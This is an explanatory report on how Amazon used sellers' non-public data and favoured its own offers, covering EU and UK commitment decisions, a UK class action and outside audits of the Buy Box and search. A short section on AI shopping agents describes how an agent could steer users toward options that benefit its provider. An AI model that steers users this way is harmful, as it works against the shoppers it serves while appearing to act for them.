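# How dominant platforms exploited their data, and what the legal evidence implies for auditing AI agents

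## What a platform that also competes can see and decide

A digital platform is a service through which other businesses reach their customers, such as a marketplace where shops list their goods, a search engine that sends visitors to websites, or an exchange that matches advertisers with publishers who have space to sell. Some companies run a platform and also compete with the businesses that use it, a position called the dual role. Amazon owns a marketplace and is also a retailer there. Google owns a search engine and a price-comparison service whose rivals depend on that search engine for visitors. Competition authorities in Europe, the United States and Asia have investigated the dual role for more than a decade. Most of their cases concern what the company knew about its rivals or where it placed them on the screen. Companies in the dual role now also build AI agents that search, compare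 and buy, and it is not obvious how an outsider could tell whether such an agent serves the shopper's interests or its owner's.

### Two routes from data to market power

Suppose a marketplace hosts forty independent sellers of kitchen goods, and the company that runs it has a retail department that sells kitchen goods there too. One of the forty, a small firm, lists a folding travel kettle at €30. The firm knows how many people opened the page, how many bought the kettle and how many returned it. The company has those figures for all forty sellers. It also knows which searches led people to the kettle, and how much sales rose in the week the firm cut the price to €27.

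The retail department can learn from these records what to sell, at what price and in what quantity. If sellers together try ten new products and lose €5,000 on each of the seven that fail, finding the three that sell costs them €35,000. A retail department that can read the sales figures can wait, skip the seven failures and order the three successes in roughly the right quantities. In December 2022 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, described a concern of this kind, which she called preliminary, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments*. She said Amazon could take fewer risks than the retailers competing on its marketplace because they had no access to such data. She said the data informed Amazon's decisions about which product to launch, what price to set, which suppliers to choose and how to manage stock.

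Much of the information on a marketplace is public, such as a folding kettle's price and reviews. But the platform also holds non-public seller data, which is information about listings and transactions that other sellers cannot see, such as revenues, shipments and page visits. This gives the platform's own business a data advantage, meaning information it can use and its rivals can neither obtain nor reproduce. Adding the sellers' figures together does not remove this advantage, because the total for all folding kettles is enough to decide whether to stock one.

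A platform can also favour itself by controlling what customers see, which requires no knowledge of any rival's business. When several sellers offer the same kettle, the marketplace decides whose offer a shopper sees first. Amazon features one seller's offer, with the purchase buttons, in a part of the product page called the Buy Box. According to Vestager, the Buy Box accounted for more than 90% of all views of offers and a similar share of transactions. The rule for choosing the featured offer can favour the marketplace's own business without naming it, for instance by giving extra weight to delivery from the marketplace's own warehouses. Self-preferencing is the general term for a platform treating its own products or services better than comparable ones from rivals.

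The two routes call for different remedies. A data silo, a rule or technical barrier that keeps one part of a company from seeing data gathered by another, would stop the retail department from studying the kettle firm's sales but wouldn't change how offers are ranked. A neutral ranking would still let the department copy the kettle. The evidence for each route also differs. Shoppers and rivals can see at least some of what a marketplace displays, but outsiders can rarely see how a company uses a sales report internally.

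People disagree about whether this does harm. A buyer who gets the kettle for €26 from the retail department is better off today. Supermarkets also study their sales data before they launch an own-brand product, and few people object. But a supermarket has bought the goods it sells, while the marketplace uses data on sales for which other firms carried the risk. If those firms come to expect a copy before they have earned back the cost of their failures, they may try fewer new products, and shoppers won't know what they missed. The size of that loss depends on how often copying happens and how much it takes from the original seller, which can only be learned from evidence.

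### Dominance, abuse and monopolisation

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe dominance as economic strength that lets a company act, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and consumers. The Commission normally starts by defining a market. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is ordinarily evidence of dominance, and below 40% the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely. It also looks at barriers that keep rivals out, which can include data that nobody else can replicate. A company whose retail department has a modest share of kettle sales can still be dominant in the market for providing marketplace services to sellers.

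A dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition, so a practice that is lawful for a small company may be an abuse for a dominant one. The European Commission must generally show that the conduct departs from "competition on the merits", roughly competition through better prices, quality and choice, and that it is capable of excluding rivals or holding them back. It need not prove direct harm to consumers. Signs of a departure from the merits include relying on resources that the company has only because it is dominant, and treating others in a biased way to favour itself. The company can answer that the conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim, or that it produced efficiencies that benefit consumers and outweigh the damage, but it must prove this. The guidelines that set out these rules are the Commission's own reading of the law, and the EU courts may read it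 differently. The Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* page records that the guidelines were adopted on 3 September 2026 and that the 2009 enforcement guidance was withdrawn.

The American counterpart is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, codified as *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011), which makes it an offence to monopolise, or attempt to monopolise, any part of trade. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the two elements of monopolisation in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). The company must have monopoly power in a relevant market, and it must have gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than through a superior product, business acumen or historical accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that courts typically infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60% together with substantial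 barriers to entry. For the second element, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, considers whether the practice has a legitimate business justification to be a key factor. Erika Douglas, a law professor at Temple University, reads the major rulings of 2025 as depending on anticompetitive effects rather than the technical category of the conduct.

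Neither EU nor U.S. competition law forbids a company to be large. The European Commission accepts that a company may become dominant through its own skill. The U.S. Supreme Court went further and called monopoly power, and the high prices that come with it, "an important element of the free-market system", because the prospect of high profits encourages people to take risks.

Neither law forbids the use of data as such. Section 2 does not mention data. Article 102 gives four examples of abuse, including unfair prices and unequal conditions for equivalent transactions, but none involves data (European Union, 2016). The list is not exhaustive, so a use of data can still be an abuse, but only if it meets the same tests as any other conduct. The objection about resources that come with dominance can be raised against a dominant marketplace that studies figures it holds only because sellers cannot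 avoid it, but not against a small shop that studies its own sales. The law is more developed on display than on the use of data. The Commission's guidelines have a section on self-preferencing but none on the use of business customers' data.

Even self-preferencing is lawful in many circumstances. The European Commission states that no general rule makes it a problem, even for a dominant company. The Commission considers factors such as whether rivals depend on the platform for customers they could not find elsewhere, whether the difference in treatment lacks a justification, and whether the favoured position sways users regardless of the product's quality. American law restricts the practice even less. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Reform and Big Tech Firms* explains that using a monopoly in one market to gain ground in a second is unlawful only if the company comes dangerously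 close to monopolising the second market, or if the move protects the monopoly it already has. A marketplace owner that sells its own kettles, for example, is unlikely to monopolise the kettle market. American courts may also treat the favouritism as a mild form of refusing to deal with rivals, which they seldom punish. The same ranking rule could therefore be an abuse in Europe and lawful in the United States. The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof of harm.

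### How firmly a case establishes anything

Accounts of these cases often run together an accusation, a settlement and a ruling. Five levels of legal certainty keep them apart:

1. A press report or complaint contains allegations. An authority's lawsuit belongs here too, however detailed it is.
2. A preliminary finding is a regulator's stated view during a case, before it has finally decided on the company's defence. In the EU it usually takes the form of a document called a statement of objections.
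3. A commitment decision makes a company's promises binding and closes the case without ruling on whether the company broke the law.
4. An infringement decision by an authority, or a liability judgment by a court, rules that the company did break the law. The company can still appeal.
5. A judgment upheld on final appeal leaves the company no ordinary way to contest the ruling.

When a judge refuses to dismiss a complaint, the ruling means only that the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true. The FTC's monopolisation suit against Meta survived the company's motion to dismiss in 2022, but the agency lost the six-week trial in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* recounts.

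Commitment decisions cause the most confusion, because they come from an authority, bind the company and change what it does. Their legal basis is Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's procedural law for competition cases. The European Commission's *Case AT.40462* (2022), which closed the investigation into Amazon's use of its sellers' private data, is a decision of this type. According to the Commission's press release, as reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2022), such a decision reaches no conclusion on whether there was an infringement. A company may offer commitments because it broke the law and wants to escape a fine, or because it did nothing wrong and wants to end an investigation that has lasted years. The decision looks the same in both cases, so readers can't infer guilt or innocence from it.

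Official wording does not always reflect this. The same press release says that Amazon "can no longer abuse its dual role", which assumes that Amazon had abused it, although the decision left that question open. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022) notice on the case says that the Commission "preliminarily found" Amazon dominant and, in the next sentence, that it "found" a distortion of competition, though both statements come from the same statement of objections.

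The promises are binding. An independent monitoring trustee checks whether the company keeps them and reports to the regulator. If the company breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total annual turnover without having to find an infringement of competition law, as EUbusiness reports of the Amazon decision. A commitment decision therefore has stronger consequences than a preliminary finding, but it adds little to that finding as evidence of what the company did.

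The levels apply to individual claims, not whole cases, because a court may uphold one allegation and reject three others in the same judgment. They also concern breaches of law rather than the underlying facts. If a company admits that its staff used certain data but denies that this was illegal, the fact is better established than the breach.

### AI agents on a marketplace

In its July 2026 opinion *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, describes AI agents as tools that have grown out of chatbots and can now reason, plan and coordinate several tasks with some autonomy. An AI shopping agent searches for, compares or buys products for a user. OpenAI's ChatGPT acts as one when it asks a user about a purchase and then compares products from many shops. The authority noted that services that complete the whole purchase inside the agent might not yet have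 reached the French market, but that users there could already get product recommendations.

An owner's agent is run by the company that owns the marketplace where it acts. One example is Rufus, the assistant Amazon added to its shopping app in 2024. An outside agent is run by another company and acts on the marketplace for a user. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released one with Comet, a web browser whose assistant could shop on Amazon through the user's account. Whether an agent is an owner's agent or an outside agent depends on where it acts, so Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature is an outside agent when it places orders on other brands' websites.

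Companies that run these agents can gain power by both routes. A marketplace owner's agent may be able to use the marketplace's records, and it can present one or two products where a results page would have listed fifty. When a customer shops through an outside agent, its provider decides much of what the customer sees, and the Autorité de la concurrence points out that shops can then no longer see how their customers behave. The authority also warns that advertising and partnerships may influence an agent's answers. An outside agent can therefore also steer, that is, move a user's choice towards an option that serves its provider better than the user, even if the provider sells no competing products.

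## Amazon and the private data of its sellers

The most detailed public account of a platform using its rivals' data is the European Commission's *Cases AT.40462* (2022), its decision of 20 December on Amazon. The Commission had taken the preliminary view that Amazon had abused a dominant position in Germany and France since January 2017 by using non-public seller data in its retail business. Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, and the Commission accepted them and closed the case without finding an infringement. The decision describes how Amazon's systems used the data, but the published version omits the names of the tools and most of the figures they worked with.

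### How the matter surfaced

The European Commission was questioning Amazon years before the case became public. Its account of Amazon's contract with its sellers relies on Amazon's answer to a request for information of 25 November 2016, and its account of Amazon's internal data rules on answers to a request of March 2017. In 2018 it sent questions to German and French retailers, manufacturers, other marketplaces and firms whose business is tracking Amazon's website. Sellers and brands complained that once they did well on Amazon, its recruitment teams contacted them and proposed that they supply Amazon instead. The Commission opened formal proceedings in July 2019.

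That same month Nate Sutton, a lawyer for Amazon, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the company did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them. In April 2020 Dana Mattioli of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees, that staff in Amazon's own-brand business had looked up figures on independent sellers' products. One was a car-boot organiser from Fortem, a small Brooklyn firm, and Amazon later launched similar organisers under its own brand. Amazon said its policy forbade using sellers' data this way and started an internal investigation. In July 2020 Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told the subcommittee he could not guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy.

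The European case was mostly about software, rather than the staff lookups the newspaper described. According to the European Commission, algorithmic tools made nearly all of the retail arm's decisions on gaps in its product range, suppliers, prices and stock. A company can truthfully deny that its staff study individual sellers even if its purchasing system uses totals computed from those sellers' records. So even if Sutton's denial was entirely accurate, it would not have answered the Commission's main concern.

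### The data delta

Every business that sells on Amazon in the EU accepts a standard contract that gives all Amazon companies free use of the data the seller supplies. Amazon owns the transaction records, and sellers get only limited rights to use them. Nothing in the contract stopped Amazon's retail arm, which the European Commission calls Amazon Retail, from using those records for its own purposes.

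Sellers can find out some of what Amazon knows. Amazon publishes lists of best sellers and gives sellers some figures through a data service, and outside firms copy its web pages and sell analysis of them. The Commission's case concerned only the remaining data, the "data delta", which sellers could neither see nor reproduce. It covered individual sellers' sales and revenues, the prices customers actually paid, shipments, cancellations, refunds, guarantee claims and the number of visits to each offer. Amazon Retail had these figures for every seller and every product category, as the transactions happened.

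Amazon Retail's systems typically worked with aggregated data, or totals that combine many records, but the European Commission did not think this answered the objection. Amazon held the raw records in real time, so it could add them up by product, brand, category, day or week, whichever suited the decision at hand. A total is enough for many such decisions, as in the example of the folding kettle. And where one firm makes almost all the sales of a product, as Fortem did with its organiser, the total nearly equals that firm's own sales. One of Amazon's internal policy documents acknowledged that aggregated seller information was commercially sensitive.

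### Four uses of the data

Amazon Retail relied on automated tools to decide when to start and stop selling a product. According to the European Commission, sellers' listing and sales data fed directly into these tools and helped them estimate future revenue and cost and set the profitability threshold a product had to reach.

In this invented example, ten products are candidates for launch. Each launch costs €20,000, and three of the ten will succeed and earn €60,000 each.

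| What the retailer can see | Launches | Cost | Earnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | €200,000 | €180,000 | Loses €20,000 |
| A public best-seller list that rules out four failures | 6 | €120,000 | €180,000 | Gains €60,000 |
| Sellers' sales figures | 3 | €60,000 | €180,000 | Gains €120,000 |

The retailer with the sales figures ends up €140,000 better off than the blind one because it avoids seven failures that would have cost that much in total. If a public list exists, however, the retailer should be compared with a competitor that reads the list. The private figures are then worth €60,000, and only this amount corresponds to the data delta.

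Figures that Amazon gave the European Commission show that in categories such as small appliances, printers and baby toys, Amazon Retail typically took between 50% and 90% of sales while offering only 2% to 15% of the products. It also won a large share of transactions almost as soon as it began to sell a product. Amazon clearly picked its products well, but these figures don't show how, because a retailer that worked its way down the public best-seller list would also offer few products and take a large share of sales.

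Amazon Retail's automated pricing system drew on non-public metrics and on information from the algorithm that chooses the Featured Offer. Sellers' own pricing tools could also send requests to that algorithm, but on worse terms, particularly for popular products whose prices change often. Amazon Retail could test a price against the algorithm before posting it. Suppose €26.80 is the highest price that wins the Featured Offer for a kettle. A seller who has to guess might ask €26.90 and lose the sale, or ask €26 and give away 80 cents. A retailer that can test first will ask €26.80. The Commission thought that sellers at this disadvantage would lose sales and might eventually stop selling the product.

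Retailers forecast demand to avoid tying up money in unsold goods or losing sales by ordering too little. Amazon Retail's planning system used data from sellers' listings and transactions to decide how much to order, especially for launches, when it had no sales history of its own. Good forecasts also brought an advantage in display, because having a product available is crucial for winning the Buy Box and for carrying the label of Prime, Amazon's membership programme with fast delivery. Sellers could forecast only from their own sales, so in the Commission's view they faced larger losses or higher costs in keeping the right amount in stock.

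Amazon Retail also needed suppliers, and the data showed which sellers were already successful and which wholesalers and manufacturers supplied them. The European Commission reports that Amazon recruited hundreds of sellers a year on each European marketplace as suppliers, and that they stopped selling there directly. The Commission regarded this as a way of removing successful competitors. This part of the case relies more on what sellers and brands told the Commission than on how Amazon's tools worked. The harm is also less clear, because a seller who agrees to become a supplier presumably expects to do better that way, although shoppers then lose an independent offer.

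The Commission argued that the four uses together shielded Amazon Retail from some of the normal risks and costs of retail and pushed other sellers away from the products in highest demand. It observed that sellers typically left when Amazon Retail entered. It did not weigh these effects against possible benefits, such as lower prices or fewer empty shelves, because a commitment decision does not require that assessment.

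### Why the internal policy did little

Amazon's rules allowed employees to access, use and pass on confidential information, including sellers' information, only as far as their job required. But the European Commission established from Amazon's own submissions that every employee in the retail and marketplace business could technically access the central system that held data on individual sellers. The policy therefore relied on each employee's judgement of what the job required. A buyer whose job was to choose products could sincerely conclude that it required looking at a rival's sales.

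Sellers could not hold Amazon to the policy either, because Amazon did not share it with them. The policy was also written for employees, so the automated tools would have kept reading the same records even if every employee had followed it.

### The data silo and its limits

Amazon offered its first set of commitments in July 2022. In the data-silo commitment, it promised not to use non-public seller data for retail operations that compete with those sellers. The promise covers data that sellers provide and data that Amazon derives from their use of its marketplace, payment and delivery services. It applies to automated systems as well as employees, and to branded goods as well as Amazon's own brands. It also covers aggregated and anonymised data, whether raw or processed, so aggregating seller data does not exempt it.

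The European Commission then asked outsiders for comments, a step called a market test, and received 25 submissions. Some respondents said that a promise not to use the data would work better with access controls or technical separation of the data sets. The Commission partly agreed. Amazon had to strengthen its technical or manual mechanisms for auditing and monitoring the retail arm's access to seller data, but it did not have to move the data into separate systems. This data silo is therefore a rule about how the data may be used, backed by checks on access.

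Respondents also worried about enforcement. The first version already provided for a monitoring trustee. The final version gave the trustee more powers and introduced a procedure for sellers to write to it about suspected breaches. This procedure probably works better for the commitments on how Amazon displays offers, where sellers can at least see the result, than for the data silo. When Amazon starts to offer a seller's best product, the seller cannot tell which records Amazon consulted and can report little more than the coincidence, so the trustee has to find out the rest from inside the company.

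Some respondents also wanted the commitments to apply when a customer reaches the marketplace through a voice assistant such as Alexa. The Commission considered that the commitments had never been limited to particular devices, but Amazon added wording to make this explicit.

If Amazon breaks a commitment, it must pay 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of the breach, but only while the commitment is in force. After some respondents argued that five years was too short, Amazon lengthened the commitments on Prime and on showing a second offer to seven years, but kept the data silo at five. With an extra six months at the start to set it up, the silo expires in about June 2028. The Digital Markets Act's own rule on business users' data has no end date.

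### The British commitments and the £2.7 billion claim

The European decision does not cover the United Kingdom, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in July 2022. It suspected that Amazon was dominant, with at least half of the market for marketplace services to sellers. The CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) closed the investigation on 3 November 2023. The commitments bar Amazon from using non-public seller data to choose products, to find suppliers or negotiate with them, to start or stop buying a product, to plan stock or to set prices. These uses are nearly the same as the four in the European case. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law, and it recorded that Amazon's offer was not an admission that it had.

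The Italian competition authority found an abuse in 2021 and fined Amazon €1.13 billion, but its decision concerned delivery services, not seller data. No authority in the EU or the UK has issued an infringement decision on Amazon's use of that data.

A British court may be the first to rule on Amazon's use of its sellers' private data. Andreas Stephan, a competition law academic, is suing Amazon on behalf of more than 200,000 sellers, in a claim that Reuters' *Amazon refused permission to appeal go-ahead for UK lawsuits from retailers, consumers* (2026) values at up to £2.7 billion. Data use is only one of five alleged abuses, although the headline of Law360's *Amazon Can Seek Seller Evidence In £2.7B Data Misuse Claim* suggests that the whole sum is about data. The other four concern the Buy Box, delivery, Prime and the punishment of sellers who charge less elsewhere. Stephan's expert,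 the economist George Houpis, puts the loss from inflated Amazon delivery fees alone at around £1 billion, so a large part of the total has little to do with seller data.

The claim can now go to trial. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO)* (2025) allowed it to proceed on an opt-out basis, which means that eligible sellers belong to the class unless they choose to leave. The tribunal did not consider whether Amazon had abused its position. The Court of Appeal's *Stephan and Hammond v Amazon* (2026) refused Amazon permission to appeal. Amazon then tried to move the larger merchants to an opt-in basis, as Law360's *Amazon Says Big Sellers Should Opt In To £2.7B Class Action* reported. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Professor Andreas Stephan* page records that this also failed, after a hearing in September 2026. The first trial is due to begin on 25 April 2028 and last about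 eight weeks, so it would finish around when the European data silo expires.

Houpis wants to measure the effect of the data directly by rerunning the automated tools Amazon used in the past on historical records, once with the non-public seller data and once without. The difference would show how Amazon Retail's prices, orders and choice of products depended on the data, and he would then estimate how many sales other merchants lost. If that proves impossible, he would compare Amazon Retail with large merchants whose products change price often and do not compete with its own. Those merchants' record in pricing and stock control would indicate how well Amazon Retail might have done without the data.

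Amazon objects that Houpis fails to separate harmful uses of the data from uses that are not anti-competitive. The Competition Appeal Tribunal left that argument for the trial, and noted that this part of the claim will fail if the use of the data is found to be competition on the merits. It added that it would be surprising if Amazon had accepted a restriction that significantly hurt its business when there was no legitimate concern to address. That is a fair point, though a company may also accept significant harm to its business to end two investigations.

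The trial could reveal much of what was withheld from the published European decision. The Competition Appeal Tribunal expects the experts to see the full text, the monitoring trustees' reports and any internal studies of what the commitments would cost Amazon. Its *Order* (2026) requires Amazon to explain which documents it provided in ten other proceedings, including the Commission's, and whether it provided or explained any relevant algorithm code. By 11 December 2026, Amazon must hand over the documents on which the parties agree.

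### Does Amazon's entry harm buyers and sellers?

Economists disagree about whether Amazon does harm when it starts to sell a product that independent sellers already offer. *Competing with Complementors* (Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, 2018) followed products on Amazon's American site. Over ten months, Amazon began to sell about 3% of them itself, and it tended to choose those with high sales and good ratings. Shipping costs for these products fell and demand rose, which suggests that buyers gained. Small sellers who faced this competition appeared less willing to expand on the platform afterwards. Amazon's choices are consistent with targeting its sellers' successful products, but shoppers can also see ratings and popularity, so the study cannot establish that Amazon used private data to choose.

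Gregory Crawford and colleagues, in *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (2022), studied home and kitchen products on the German site. Amazon's entry looked to them more like mildly expanding the market than taking sales from other merchants. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's remark that sellers typically leave when Amazon Retail enters. The difference may partly be because the Commission concentrated on best-selling products, while the economists studied a whole department, including many products that sell slowly. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the published decision does not include the underlying data.

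Theoretical work has shifted attention from whether platforms compete with their sellers to the conditions under which they do. Andrei Hagiu, Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright modelled a complete ban on platforms selling on their own marketplaces in *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?* (2022). The ban often helped sellers but left consumers or society as a whole worse off, partly because the platform's own offers keep sellers' prices down. Narrower rules against imitating sellers' products and steering buyers to the platform's own did better. In *Insider Imitation*, Erik Madsen and Nikhil Vellodi found that banning platforms from using marketplace data could either encourage or discourage innovation, depending on the kind of product.

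Changing the earnings in the invented example shows the source of the disagreement. If each of the three successes earns €80,000 instead of €60,000, a seller who launches all ten products spends €200,000, earns €240,000 and makes €40,000. If Amazon enters later and takes a quarter of the earnings on each success, the seller is left with €180,000 and loses €20,000. A seller who foresees this will not launch anything. If Amazon takes only a tenth, the seller still makes €16,000 and goes ahead, and buyers may also get a lower price. Whether Amazon's entry does more harm than good therefore depends largely on how much it takes and how well sellers anticipate this, and the published studies give only indirect evidence on both.

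According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, even Houpis, the expert for the British sellers, is not certain that Amazon Retail's decisions to start and stop selling products caused merchants a loss. He found that about 19% of the Amazon Retail offers that won the Buy Box faced no rival offer. Some merchants may have stayed away because they expected to lose, but some of these products may simply have had no other seller. Houpis plans to compare the number of rival offers before and after the British commitments, which were due to be in place by May 2024. Amazon replies that the comparison would be unreliable because too much else about the marketplace has changed since then.

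## Whether Amazon favours its own offers in the Buy Box and in search

Anyone can see whose offer Amazon puts in the Buy Box and which product it lists first in a search, so self-preferencing should be easier to prove than misuse of data. Outsiders have collected millions of Amazon's search results, and several studies found its own products nearer the top than rivals' products with similar prices and reviews. But outsiders can't see how Amazon ranks products, so they can't rule out that its own products deserved their higher positions. The European Commission could demand to know how Amazon scored competing offers, and it found a flaw that outsiders would have struggled to find.

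### How Amazon chose the Featured Offer

The second case that the European Commission closed in December 2022, AT.40703, was about the Buy Box in Germany, France and Spain. As in the data case, the Commission's concerns remained preliminary and it made no finding of infringement.

Amazon chose the Featured Offer in two steps. It first decided which sellers qualified. Amazon Retail qualified automatically, and so did sellers who paid for Fulfilment by Amazon to store and ship their goods from Amazon's warehouses. Sellers who stored and shipped their own goods had to meet minimum standards. An algorithm then scored the qualifying offers on several attributes and selected the one with the highest score. The published decision omits most of the attributes and their weights.

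Most sales come through the Buy Box, so a seller gained little from having the second-ranked offer. Between 2017 and 2019, customers on the German, French and Spanish sites opened the full list of offers on fewer than 10% of their visits. From 2020 Amazon replaced that list with a pop-up window, and fewer than 10% of customers looked at it.

### The ratings that customers left by accident

From 2015 until spring 2020, an offer's score depended partly on how well the seller had performed. Amazon assumed a rating of 100% for its own retail arm, Amazon Retail, and for sellers who used its warehouses, and applied a different method to sellers who shipped their own goods. Customers could rate every seller except Amazon Retail, so there was ordinarily no customer rating to compare with the 100% Amazon assumed for it.

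A technical error had let customers rate Amazon Retail in thousands of transactions. Screenshots from several Amazon sites showed that these ratings were typically between 80% and 100%, and that many sellers who shipped their own goods had higher ratings. Amazon's records for 2017 and 2018 suggested that its retail arm and the sellers who used its warehouses also fell short of 100% on other measures of performance. The European Commission concluded that the assumed rating of 100% was artificial and probably unjustified.

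An invented example illustrates the effect of assuming that Amazon Retail has a 100% rating. Suppose the algorithm treats one percentage point of rating as equal to 10 cents of price. Amazon Retail sells a kettle for €27.00 and has a true rating of 92%, while an independent seller asks €26.70 and has a rating of 96%. The independent seller is cheaper and better rated, so it should win. If the algorithm counts Amazon Retail's rating as 100%, Amazon's four-point lead is worth 40 cents, which outweighs the 30-cent difference in price, and Amazon wins. The assumption lets Amazon charge almost 40 cents more than this rival and still win, whereas with true ratings it would have to charge at least 40 cents less.

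The ratings appeared on public web pages, so an outsider could have copied them but would not have known that the algorithm ignored them. The Commission asked Amazon about the ratings on 30 November 2019, and in June 2020 Amazon introduced measures that tracked the performance of every seller, including itself. It is unclear whether the questions prompted the change.

Other differences remained. When Amazon expected a carrier to be late, it showed customers a later delivery date, and it pushed the date back further for sellers who shipped their own goods than for its own network, even under the same conditions. Amazon said it did this because reliable dates spare customers disappointment. Offers eligible for Prime also nearly always scored higher. Amazon Retail and sellers who used Amazon's warehouses were eligible by default, while other sellers had to qualify through a separate programme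 and use the one carrier Amazon had approved for each site.

### Wins against matching offers

The European Commission also examined contests in which a rival matched Amazon Retail's offer on price, seller rating and delivery speed. This is a simple matched test, which compares options that differ in only one feature, here the seller. If only those three attributes counted, Amazon Retail would win about half of its contests against a single matching rival, and fewer against several. It won 80% to 90% of them, according to the published version, which does not give the number of contests or explain how close a match had to be.

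Amazon Retail did about as well against Prime-eligible sellers who used Amazon's warehouses. This is the most puzzling result in the decision, because those sellers had the same automatic qualification, assumed rating and delivery network, so none of the advantages described above can explain why they lost. Amazon's algorithm may have rewarded something else that Amazon Retail did better, such as keeping more stock, or it may have favoured Amazon Retail in a way that can't be seen in the published text. The Commission cautiously concluded that competition on the merits could not be the only explanation.

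A high win rate is also weaker evidence of a large preference than it looks. The offer with the highest score takes the whole Buy Box, so a seller who always leads by a hundredth of a point wins every time. The 80% figure therefore measures how often Amazon Retail won, but a regulator would need the scores to know by how much.

Sellers who shipped their own goods did worst. They won fewer than 20% of contests against sellers who used Amazon's warehouses, and the pattern held when price, rating and delivery speed were the same.

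### The second displayed offer and the Italian decision

Amazon promised to apply the same conditions and weights to every seller when it chooses the Featured Offer, and to stop using Prime eligibility as a criterion. It also promised to show a second offer next to the Featured Offer, with the same information and means of purchase. After the market test, Amazon made this second offer more prominent. Amazon must report how shoppers respond to the second offer, and the European Commission can ask for changes to the design.

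The second offer appears only if it differs from the Featured Offer in price or delivery time, so a slower but cheaper seller may gain from it, but one who matches Amazon Retail on both gains nothing. Amazon Retail's success was hardest to explain against sellers who matched it in this way. Those sellers have to rely on the promise of equal scoring, which expires in about June 2028, two years before the promise to show a second offer.

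These commitments do not apply in Italy, because the Italian competition authority had already ruled on related conduct on 30 November 2021. It decided that Amazon had abused its dominant position by reserving the Prime label and other benefits, including a better chance of winning the Buy Box, for sellers who used its delivery service. This case led to the €1.13 billion fine. Amazon disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal. The Italian decision is legally firmer than the Commission's because it found an infringement. But the authority objected to Amazon favouring its delivery business and the sellers who paid for it, so the decision does not establish that Amazon's algorithm favoured Amazon Retail over a seller who used the same warehouses.

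### What outsiders measured at the Buy Box

In *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) show how much a test can reveal without internal data. They ran 100 popular searches on Amazon's Indian, American, German and French sites, opened the products on the first page of results and recorded who won the Buy Box when several sellers competed. They recorded more than 70,000 of these contests in two weeks. Amazon won over 80% of those it entered, which is close to the Commission's figure. In India, where Amazon is not allowed to sell directly, they counted its joint ventures. In the United States and India, a quarter of Amazon's wins came when at least one rival was cheaper. The figure was about 14% in Germany and 12% in France.

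A cheaper offer can still be worse, for example because it arrives a week later, so the researchers asked 200 people which seller they would choose. In each country, they used 15 products for which Amazon had won the Buy Box without having the lowest price, and showed participants the four cheapest offers with their prices, ratings and delivery options. Participants chose Amazon 31% of the time, whereas the algorithm had featured Amazon more than 80% of the time for the same products.

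That is a large gap, but the researchers deliberately chose products on which Amazon was not the cheapest, so 31% does not measure how often shoppers prefer Amazon in general. Survey respondents, who spend no money, may also care less than real shoppers about a late parcel or a difficult return. Dash and colleagues conclude only that their results raise doubts about whether the algorithm follows shoppers' preferences.

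### Search results and recommendations

Search is harder to audit than the Buy Box because a search for "kettle" returns many different kettles, while the sellers competing for a Buy Box all offer the same product. Most tests of search measure whether Amazon favours its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, which is a separate question from whether it favours its retail arm when that arm sells other companies' brands.

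*How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021), by the American news organisation The Markup, is one of the best-known tests of whether Amazon favours its own brands in search. Its journalists ran 11,342 popular searches in January 2021 and kept the 3,492 whose first page included a brand that Amazon owned or sold exclusively. These brands made up 5.8% of the listings but took 19.5% of the top spots. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the listings and took 20.8% of the top spots, and advertisers bought the rest. A listing for one of Amazon's brands was therefore about 12 times as likely to be at the top as one for a competing brand.

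The journalists then trained a statistical model on 1,415 pairs of products, each consisting of the first and second unsponsored results on a page, to predict which had come first. The model was right 73.2% of the time when it used seven facts about the products, including star ratings, number of reviews and whether the brand was Amazon's. Its accuracy fell to 63.5% when the journalists left out whether the brand was Amazon's, and was 70.7% when they used that fact alone.

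Amazon replied that it did not favour its store brands in search. About 84% of the top spots given to its brands were labelled "featured from our brands", and Amazon called these merchandising placements rather than search results. If so, much of the difference came from space Amazon had reserved for itself, and relatively little from how it ranked everything else. A shopper would still have seen Amazon's product first. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that The Markup commissioned, only 17% expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands.

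The model did not include prices, and the journalists could not observe clicks, sales or returns. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by comparing two lists of recommendations that Amazon showed for the same products on its Indian site. One contained products that customers had also viewed, and the other contained sponsored products. A backpack's quality is the same whichever list it appears in, so quality alone cannot explain why it appears far more often in one of them.

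They collected these lists for 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. The average Amazon battery appeared on the pages of 46 other products in the first list and 520 in the sponsored one. The averages for other companies' batteries were 11 and 9. Amazon's backpacks averaged 45 and 164, and other backpacks 34 and 52. After the researchers adjusted for ratings, reviews and delivery, Amazon-brand backpacks had about 17% fewer recommendations than other backpacks in the first list and about twice as many in the sponsored one.

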